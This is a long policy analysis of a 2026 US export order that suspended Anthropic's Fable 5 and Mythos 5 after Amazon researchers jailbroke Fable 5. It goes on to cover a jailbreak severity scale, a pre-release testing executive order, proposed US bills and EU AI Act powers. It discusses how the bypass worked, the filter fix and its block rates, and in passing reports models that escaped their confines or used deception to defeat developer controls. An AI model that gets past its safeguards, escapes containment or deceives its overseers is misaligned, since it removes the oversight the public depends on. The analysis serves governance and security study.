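Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the shutdown cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives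 and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second one. He wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and listed organisations that could use Mythos 5 without a licence. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. When the controls ended on June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5 back, so officials kept some influence over access even without a licence requirement.

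### What the two sides said had happened

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes Sacks's description of the danger and contrasts it with Anthropic's.

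| Question | The government, according to Sacks | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What did the testers find? | A way through the guardrails between Fable 5 and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos | A narrow technique that unlocked routine defensive work |
| How dangerous was it? | It enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" | It exposed minor flaws that weaker public models could also find |
| Why did the order follow? | Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety, and the government acted "reluctantly" | The government overreacted and gave no specific details of its concern |

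Few government documents relate to the dispute. The Commerce Department published neither letter, though journalists obtained copies. In the first, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

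In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, answered questions before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's unit that tests advanced models, and described no findings.

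Anthropic published more, although it was defending itself. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

These tests show that Amazon's examples required no special ability. They don't show what the same technique could have gotten Fable 5 to do on harder targets, which is what matters for Sacks's claim. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its results cover only the examples in the report. A better test would apply the bypass to software in which weaker models find nothing.

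Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, examined Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), she describes prompts designed to support defensive work, with no mass exploitation. She found the bypass easy, as Fortune (2026) reports, but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk that attackers would use it. She was not a neutral reviewer, because Anthropic chose her, but she had read the findings.

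Bove cites a Politico report that supports half of Sacks's account of the refusal, that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. The other half, that he also refused to fix the fault, comes from the administration. The person close to Anthropic told Freifeld and Shepardson that officials had contacted the company on the Friday of the order. If that was their first contact, Anthropic had hours at most to study the finding and train a new filter.

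### The law behind the letter

Because the government had dropped its 2025 weights rule, the Commerce Department's control list had no entry that covered the models. The department instead sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for restricting chip sales to China, usually to particular buyers. Kessler said the letters, unlike licence applications, do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

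Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence when an item could reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, at 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used the second provision before.

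Neither provision fits the order easily. The first concerns particular countries, but the order covered citizens of Canada and Japan as well as China. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the fear of foreign intelligence services has a factual basis but finds no precedent for using it to require licences worldwide. The second provision belongs to a section of the act that also requires an interagency and public-notice process, and four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed that process. Their letter of June 18, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), put twelve questions to Lutnick.

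The order applied to people inside the United States through the concept of a deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its office, the law can treat this as an export to Canada. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. But a deemed export requires a "release" of "technology" or source code, and it is doubtful that a chat with Fable 5 involves either.

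The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any item for which the models were required. The definition includes the word "models", but that wording dates from at least 1996. Rozenshtein suggests that the technology could instead be the model's answers, since instructions for a cyberattack could be information required to use controlled hacking tools. The essay in Harvard Law Review replies that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, and that answers nobody has yet requested cannot have been released.

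The argument for a release is even weaker. A user sends and receives text but never sees the weights, architecture or code. When the bureau revised its rules in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked this power.

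The government's best reply is that access lets a rival distil the model, copying its abilities without obtaining the weights. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison probably understates how practical distillation has become, judging by the campaigns that Anthropic has reported. But distillation requires a large number of queries, so the risk could justify limits on suspicious mass use. A lawyer who asks for ten draft contracts gets nothing that would help to rebuild the model.

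Treating access to a model as a release of it would also create a problem for the government, because export law exempts widely disseminated software. If every answer from Fable 5 counted as a release of the model, Anthropic had arguably already released it to the general public.

Weights fit export law much better than hosted access does, because there is an identifiable item, a moment of transfer and a recipient whom the government can approve or refuse. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that hosted access lets a capability be used across the border without transferring possession of it. However, a control on weights alone would have done little about the Amazon finding, because Fable 5's weights stayed on the provider's servers. It would have affected only foreign employees who worked with the weights, and Rozenshtein notes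 that some of them might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", and asked the court to set the order aside. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to a late July notice from Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

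### What Anthropic changed

Fable 5's filters block some requests that Anthropic thinks are probably harmless, which the company calls the safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filters should then unlock only harmless or borderline work. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, accepting that the model would refuse more legitimate requests. The company says Amazon's finding falls within the margin.

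A later post from Anthropic makes this description harder to accept in full. In it, Anthropic sorts security work into four groups, from prohibited to benign. The filters are supposed to block exploit development, which is in a high-risk group, but they only partly block the low-risk group that includes finding flaws other models can find. Amazon's researchers mainly obtained flaws of this kind, but they also obtained one piece of demonstration code that looks like exploit development. The government therefore had some reason to think the safeguards had failed, even if that code gave attackers nothing new.

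Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The block rate applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how often rewordings or new methods would be blocked. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic therefore also needs to detect accounts that make repeated attempts.

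The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but didn't say how many more. If wrongly blocked requests rose from one in a thousand to two, it would be a nuisance, but a rise to one in twenty would make the model much less useful to programmers. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the fix was worthwhile.

CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their reported view of the original safeguards seems at odds with the order, since Kessler had named CAISI as the office that assesses such risks. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, though, and the public knows CAISI's opinion only through Anthropic.

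The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick announced on X that the department had withdrawn the controls after evaluating the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

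### Scoring the disputed jailbreak

During the dispute, developers and officials had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no practical consequence, to CJS-4, for critical findings. Each level is meant to be several times more severe than the one below.

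Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level if it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, reviewers stop scoring and rate it CJS-0.

| Axis | What raises the score | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can do things that their existing tools cannot | Zero if Anthropic's comparison holds, high if Sacks is right |
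| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Above zero, since it exposed several flaws, but its reach is unclear |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | The bypass was easy; building a real attack from it may not have been |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find or obtain the technique | High, because it was simple and the press soon described it |

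Based on Anthropic's evidence, the finding is CJS-0, however easy the bypass was. On Sacks's account, it would belong near the top of the scale, because an easy technique would have given many people the abilities of an expert attacker. The scale cannot settle the dispute without evidence of how much help the technique gave beyond other available tools.

This is the marginal-risk test again, and its baseline changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became known in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw would have been serious then but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects it. A changing baseline does less harm here than in decisions to publish weights, because the provider of a hosted model can review an old finding and tighten its filters at any time.

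The rule about stopping at zero deserves more suspicion. It is reasonable if reviewers have tried the technique on difficult tasks. But if they have only repeated the original report's examples, they could dismiss a dangerous jailbreak because its discoverer happened to choose easy targets. Anthropic also wrote the rule after the dispute, and it produces the conclusion the company wanted.

An independent reviewer would help with both problems. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations and test them on models from several developers. It suggests a similar set of four criteria, including whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks that the model carries out by itself. That difference matters for cyberattacks, which usually take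 many steps.

### Whether the order fitted the danger

The order's speed is its most defensible feature. A provider can switch a hosted model off and on, so a mistaken suspension does limited damage, whereas a delay could have let attackers use the model. If officials honestly believed that anyone could unlock the abilities of Mythos 5, acting before they had a full report was reasonable. But an emergency measure should expire unless the government renews it with better evidence. This one had no end date and was to last until the bureau revised it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

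The order's scope is harder to defend, because it did not match the problem Sacks described. Americans could also use the bypass to commit cybercrimes, but the order restricted access by nationality. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A jailbreak of Fable 5 also didn't justify taking Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, who already had that version with fewer safeguards.

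Fear of foreign espionage would better explain why the order covered both models and depended on nationality. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. for Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* mentions reports that officials had already worried about China-linked groups gaining access to Mythos. But Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, and a better filter on Fable 5 would not stop a spy from gaining access to Mythos 5. Neither explanation accounts for the whole order, which is a good reason to want the government to explain it.

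The government had milder options. CNAS lists several responses to a jailbreak, from patching it, through broader repairs and identity checks, to cutting off public access. The eventual remedy, a stricter filter, was near the mild end of that list. But Anthropic took more than two weeks to deliver it, and a government convinced of grave danger might not have wanted to leave the model running that long. CNAS also notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours of testing the model and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. Some jailbreak is nearly always available, so the existence of one can't be enough to justify a shutdown.

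The public evidence doesn't show that this jailbreak was unusually dangerous. If Kimi K2.7 gave the same help, the order did little to limit attackers, who could switch to that Chinese model, which the order didn't cover. The four members of Congress asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them against the same standard. They also offered a classified meeting, so the government could have answered without publishing secrets. The government may have had stronger evidence than it disclosed, but outsiders can't count undisclosed evidence in its favor.

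The lack of stated reasons also encouraged suspicion about the government's motives. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. In August, a judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). However, a divided appeals panel let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). This history makes retaliation plausible but does not prove it. The government also reviewed an OpenAI model that June, which suggests that its concern was not only with Anthropic.

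Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that it should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The June order came with no published assessment and no such protection. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but no criteria had been published, and the department that imposed the requirement would decide the application.

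Mayer Brown suggests a more regular method within existing export law. Once the bureau had identified the technical features that make a model dangerous, it could publish them in a temporary category of its control list. Every developer could then see whether its model qualified, and would face the same rule. It would still be unclear whether hosted access is an export, which only Congress or a court can settle.

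Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, negotiated instead of challenging the order in court. Legion's case is also over, so the bureau can use the same disputed power against the next developer.

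## Government review before release: the 2026 executive order, the bills and EU law

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed a much milder measure, Executive Order 14409. It lets developers volunteer their most capable models for government testing before release, but developers still decide whether to release them. Members of Congress have since drafted bills that would let officials block a model. The European Commission has had a similar power in the EU since August 2026, though it does not approve models in advance.

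### What the executive order set up

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA.

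In the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can use it to find out whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive the model early.

The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public may wait much longer. They are also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the framework. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to a news account reposted on the blog asapdba.

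Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the effect of the cut. Anthropic announced the model and its first partners 42 days after its staff began using it. A 30-day review starting on the first day of internal use would have ended before the announcement. A 90-day review would have given officials time for more thorough tests, but partners would have had to wait almost seven more weeks to use the model to repair their systems.

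The government had tested unreleased models before the 2026 order. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Those agreements were voluntary too, and CAISI could not veto a release. Under the order, an intelligence agency makes the central decision, and CAISI's parent body is only consulted on the design of the process.

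A good reason to choose the NSA is that its staff know how states attack networks, including by methods they cannot discuss in public. But the agency also breaks into foreign systems, and it could use early access to a powerful model to find security flaws that it would rather exploit than report. The order provides for limits on how the government may use the models it receives, and the risk of such misuse depends largely on what those limits are.

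Project Glasswing had shown that AI models find flaws faster than people fix them, and the order also addressed this problem. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 30 days to form a clearinghouse with industry that would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which patches come first. It also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

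### What the ban on licensing does and does not rule out

Under the final clause of section 3 of the order, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use the order alone to make the voluntary framework compulsory. They can still use their powers under other laws, which a later section expressly preserves. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence requirement on Fable 5 ten days later without contradicting the order's text, even if the two fitted together badly as policy.

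The order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not rely on the order to challenge the decision. This matters little while designation leads only to voluntary testing, but it would matter more if customers, insurers or other agencies began to treat designation as a judgment of whether a model is safe.

The framework may be less voluntary in practice than it looks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate proposal to require approval before release as in effect formalising the Trump administration's current approach. Since the order against Anthropic, a company that skips a voluntary review risks officials using a compulsory power instead, even though that power's legality is unsettled.

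### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The 60 days ended on August 1, 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. The administration completed a framework that month but did not publish it. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

If so, the exclusion is odd. Publishing weights is the only form of release a developer cannot undo, so checking a model beforehand is more useful there than for any other release. Such a check is also feasible, since Z.AI arranged one for GLM-5.3. The exclusion would make sense if officials assumed that open models would stay well below the threshold, or if they feared that testing would look like a first step towards a ban. The first reason would weaken as more capable open models were released.

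There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A good cyber test contains realistic targets and working attacks, which criminals could copy. Published tasks also tend to end up in training data, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill. If developers knew the exact threshold, they could tune a model to score just below it while leaving most of its abilities intact. Hostile states would also learn from a published benchmark which attacks worry American officials most.

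Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test measures what it should. The benchmark could consist mostly of tasks that every recent model can do, as Anthropic found with the Cybench challenges, or it could miss the long attacks on whole networks that matter most. Developers cannot easily plan around a threshold they don't know, and a small company without cleared staff will find it harder to discuss the results than a large one with a Washington office. Outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had applied the same standard to a company they liked and one they were fighting in court. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but this helps only those the agencies choose.

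The arguments for secrecy all concern the test tasks and the passing score, not the procedure, and the order called only for the benchmark to be classified. The government could publish the framework's rules and time limits, a general description of the abilities it tests, and a list of the models it has reviewed without helping an attacker or a developer that wanted to cheat. The list would show which models released since August went through the process. The public now learns this only if the developer or an official discloses it.

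### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29, six companies signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord relies on independent audits and companies' internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

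The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, each company has until the end of December to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor to do the same. Companies face no penalty for missing the deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

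An auditor can cover much that the June framework does not, such as biological risks and how a company uses its models internally. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and under a voluntary accord it can ignore the findings. Four weeks is very little time to find a firm with the right skills, agree what it may see and clear its staff, so companies are more likely to have signed contracts by New Year than completed audits.

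### Bills that would let the government block a model

Several proposals in Congress would give officials binding power. They differ mainly in how much danger the government would have to show.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the summer's first discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a broad draft that also covered workforce training and international standards. In July the two produced the FRONTIER Act, a bill devoted to the most advanced models. Its emergency section would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The secretary could also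 issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act a day after the date on that bill's text. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped their confines, which *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) calls an "unprecedented" cyber incident. Their bill would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

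Senators from both parties were also negotiating an AI safety bill. In September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected the bill as early as the following week. According to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

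Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. Its spokesperson said the draft carries out the policy framework the company had promoted since June, when Dario Amodei argued publicly for the government to have the power to block models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

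The two newest proposals are the strictest. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, from Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy, appeared as an outline in November and as a discussion draft on December 2. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

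| Proposal | Danger needed before the government can act | Who decides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Imminent catastrophic risk, found in writing | Commerce secretary | Trahan has revised it; Obernolte has not formally joined the new version |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A system that could cause catastrophic harm | Homeland Security Department | Introduced in the House in July |
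| Senate draft | An unsafe model | The federal government | Reported in September as under negotiation |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | The federal government, informed by registered evaluators | Offered to members of Congress |
| MONITOR Act | None; the developer needs approval first | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced in the Senate |
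| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet standards, or unacceptable danger; serious and immediate danger for emergency orders | Commerce secretary | Discussion draft |

None of these bills is law. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which improves the prospects of the stricter bills, but all of them lapse when the outgoing Congress ends and would have to be reintroduced. The president could also veto a bill, and his own policy relies on voluntary commitments. As Hashim and colleagues note, the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three leading bills with sponsors from both parties, but having one Republican sponsor does not guarantee that it will pass.

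The proposed treatment of state AI laws has changed quickly. The September Senate draft would have overridden them, and Anthropic's draft would override some. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues treat as serious contenders in December (the revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE) all leave stronger state laws in place. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".

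California and New York already have laws that federal rules could build on. California's SB 53 requires large developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to publish a safety framework, report on new models before deployment and notify the state of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

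### How much evidence an emergency should need

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, which appeared after the SAFE outline but before the draft text, objects that officials would have to judge under pressure what counts as "serious and immediate danger". The same is true of "imminent catastrophic risk".

Anthropic's draft is more precise about how large the harm must be, but it doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. Suppose a model creates a 1% chance of an attack that injures 10,000 people. The expected number of injuries is 100, twice the draft's limit of 50, but there is a 99% chance that no attack happens. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether that is a risk of injuring more than 50 people.

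The word "imminent" may restrict the power more than the numbers do. Someone who uses a model to develop a biological weapon may need many months, so the danger at release can be severe without being imminent. Officials could not call it imminent until they knew about a particular plot. That might still be early enough for a hosted model, because the provider could cut off access, but it would be too late for published weights. A single emergency standard therefore cannot suit both kinds of release. The public evidence about Fable 5's jailbreak would probably not have met Anthropic's standard, and the company surely noticed this when it began promoting the draft that autumn.

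The July text of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a broader test for ordinary safety work, under which mitigation is acceptable only if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In 2024, NTIA would have restricted open weights only if their risks substantially outweighed their benefits. A developer would therefore pass NTIA's test but fail the bill's if the risks and benefits were about equal or nobody could tell which were greater.

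Officials can only apply such tests if they hear about problems. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July bill, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls outside a test, and loss of control over a model. Theft of weights would therefore be reportable as soon as it was discovered, even if no one had misused the copy. But the analysis also points out that the government would learn of far more incidents than it could act on, because its emergency power covers only very large dangers.

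The proposals also differ on who should do the testing. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check developers' work. Anthropic's draft lets developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants another contract would still have a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER bill would have Congress's audit office report each year on whether the verification organisations remain independent, which would reveal any loss of independence but leave the financial incentive in place. The SAFE draft's government testers would not depend on developers for contracts, but agencies would need to hire many people who could earn much more at AI companies.

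Anthropic's draft requires an evaluator who finds an imminent risk to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment, which could cause a dangerous delay. If the danger became clear in the first week of a six-week assessment, the evaluator could wait more than five weeks and still meet the deadline. Counting the 72 hours from the discovery would fix this.

### Time limits, appeals and open weights

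If the commerce secretary had needed a written finding for the June order, as the FRONTIER Act would require, the secretary would have had to state the danger behind it, and a court would have had something to review. The bill also allows provisional orders, since early evidence is often incomplete. These are easiest to defend if they expire within days unless the secretary supports them with a full finding, because a developer cannot wait months for a court while its product is off the market. The SAFE sponsors promise due process in general terms.

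The SAFE draft has a different timing problem. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately after enactment, but most other measures would wait 18 months. If the bill became law in July 2027, government testing and safety standards would begin around January 2029. Until then, the government could stop a model in an emergency, but officials would not have routine access to the tests they would use to determine whether there was one.

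An emergency order also has no effect on weights that people have already downloaded. This problem is greatest under the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. Read literally, that requirement would stop developers from publishing any covered model's weights, unless the law made an exception or required them to shut down only their own copies.

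The SAFE draft would also allow CAISI to require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources they put into development, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would restrict the creation of a capability, whereas the earlier cases, from GPT-2 to Mythos Preview, restricted access to a capability that already existed.

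### Whether closed models should need a licence

Some developers were early supporters of licensing advanced models. OpenAI openly advocated it in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The MONITOR Act would now make approval a condition of release.

A licensing system keeps a model off the market until the government approves it, while a power to block lets the model go on sale unless the government finds a reason to stop it. Licensing therefore protects the public better when a regulator is short of staff or evidence, but it also does more harm to useful products. If each review took 60 days and a regulator could handle three at once, it could approve about 18 models a year, and any others would have to wait, even if they were harmless.

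The case for a licence is weaker for hosted models, because the provider can withdraw them as soon as problems appear, and officials with a power to block can require it to. A licence makes more sense if the worst harm comes suddenly or from the developer's own use of the model. Switching off an account after an attack does not undo the attack, and it may be impossible to switch off a model that has escaped its developer's control.

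A licence also tends to favour established companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand delays. This objection is valid, but its strength depends on the threshold. A system that covered only the few frontier models would mostly affect firms that already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The risk to competition would grow if the threshold stayed fixed while training became cheaper, because ordinary companies would eventually cross it.

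### What the European Union can already do

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, lets developers release general-purpose models without a license or other approval, but they have duties from the start and the European Commission can intervene.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities are among the most advanced and could cause harm on a large scale. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

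A developer in this group must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Many developers have signed a code of practice that details these duties. Under the code, they submit a safety report to the Commission's AI Office by the time they put the model on the market. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

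Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission go further in stages. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

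Although these are called "requests" in Article 93, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which have full power to review a fine.

The Commission needs less evidence to act than the American emergency bills require. It can require measures that reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. For restriction or withdrawal, the article requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, which is the general test for all measures. The danger need not be imminent, and a restriction has no automatic end date. Before acting, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer,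 and it can make the developer's promises legally binding instead of imposing its own measures.

These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the developers' duties did. The gradual procedure is better suited to a dispute about whether a company has tested properly than to a sudden danger, because information requests, an evaluation and a dialogue could each take weeks. By contrast, the June order took Anthropic's models offline on the day it arrived.

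### One model under three sets of rules

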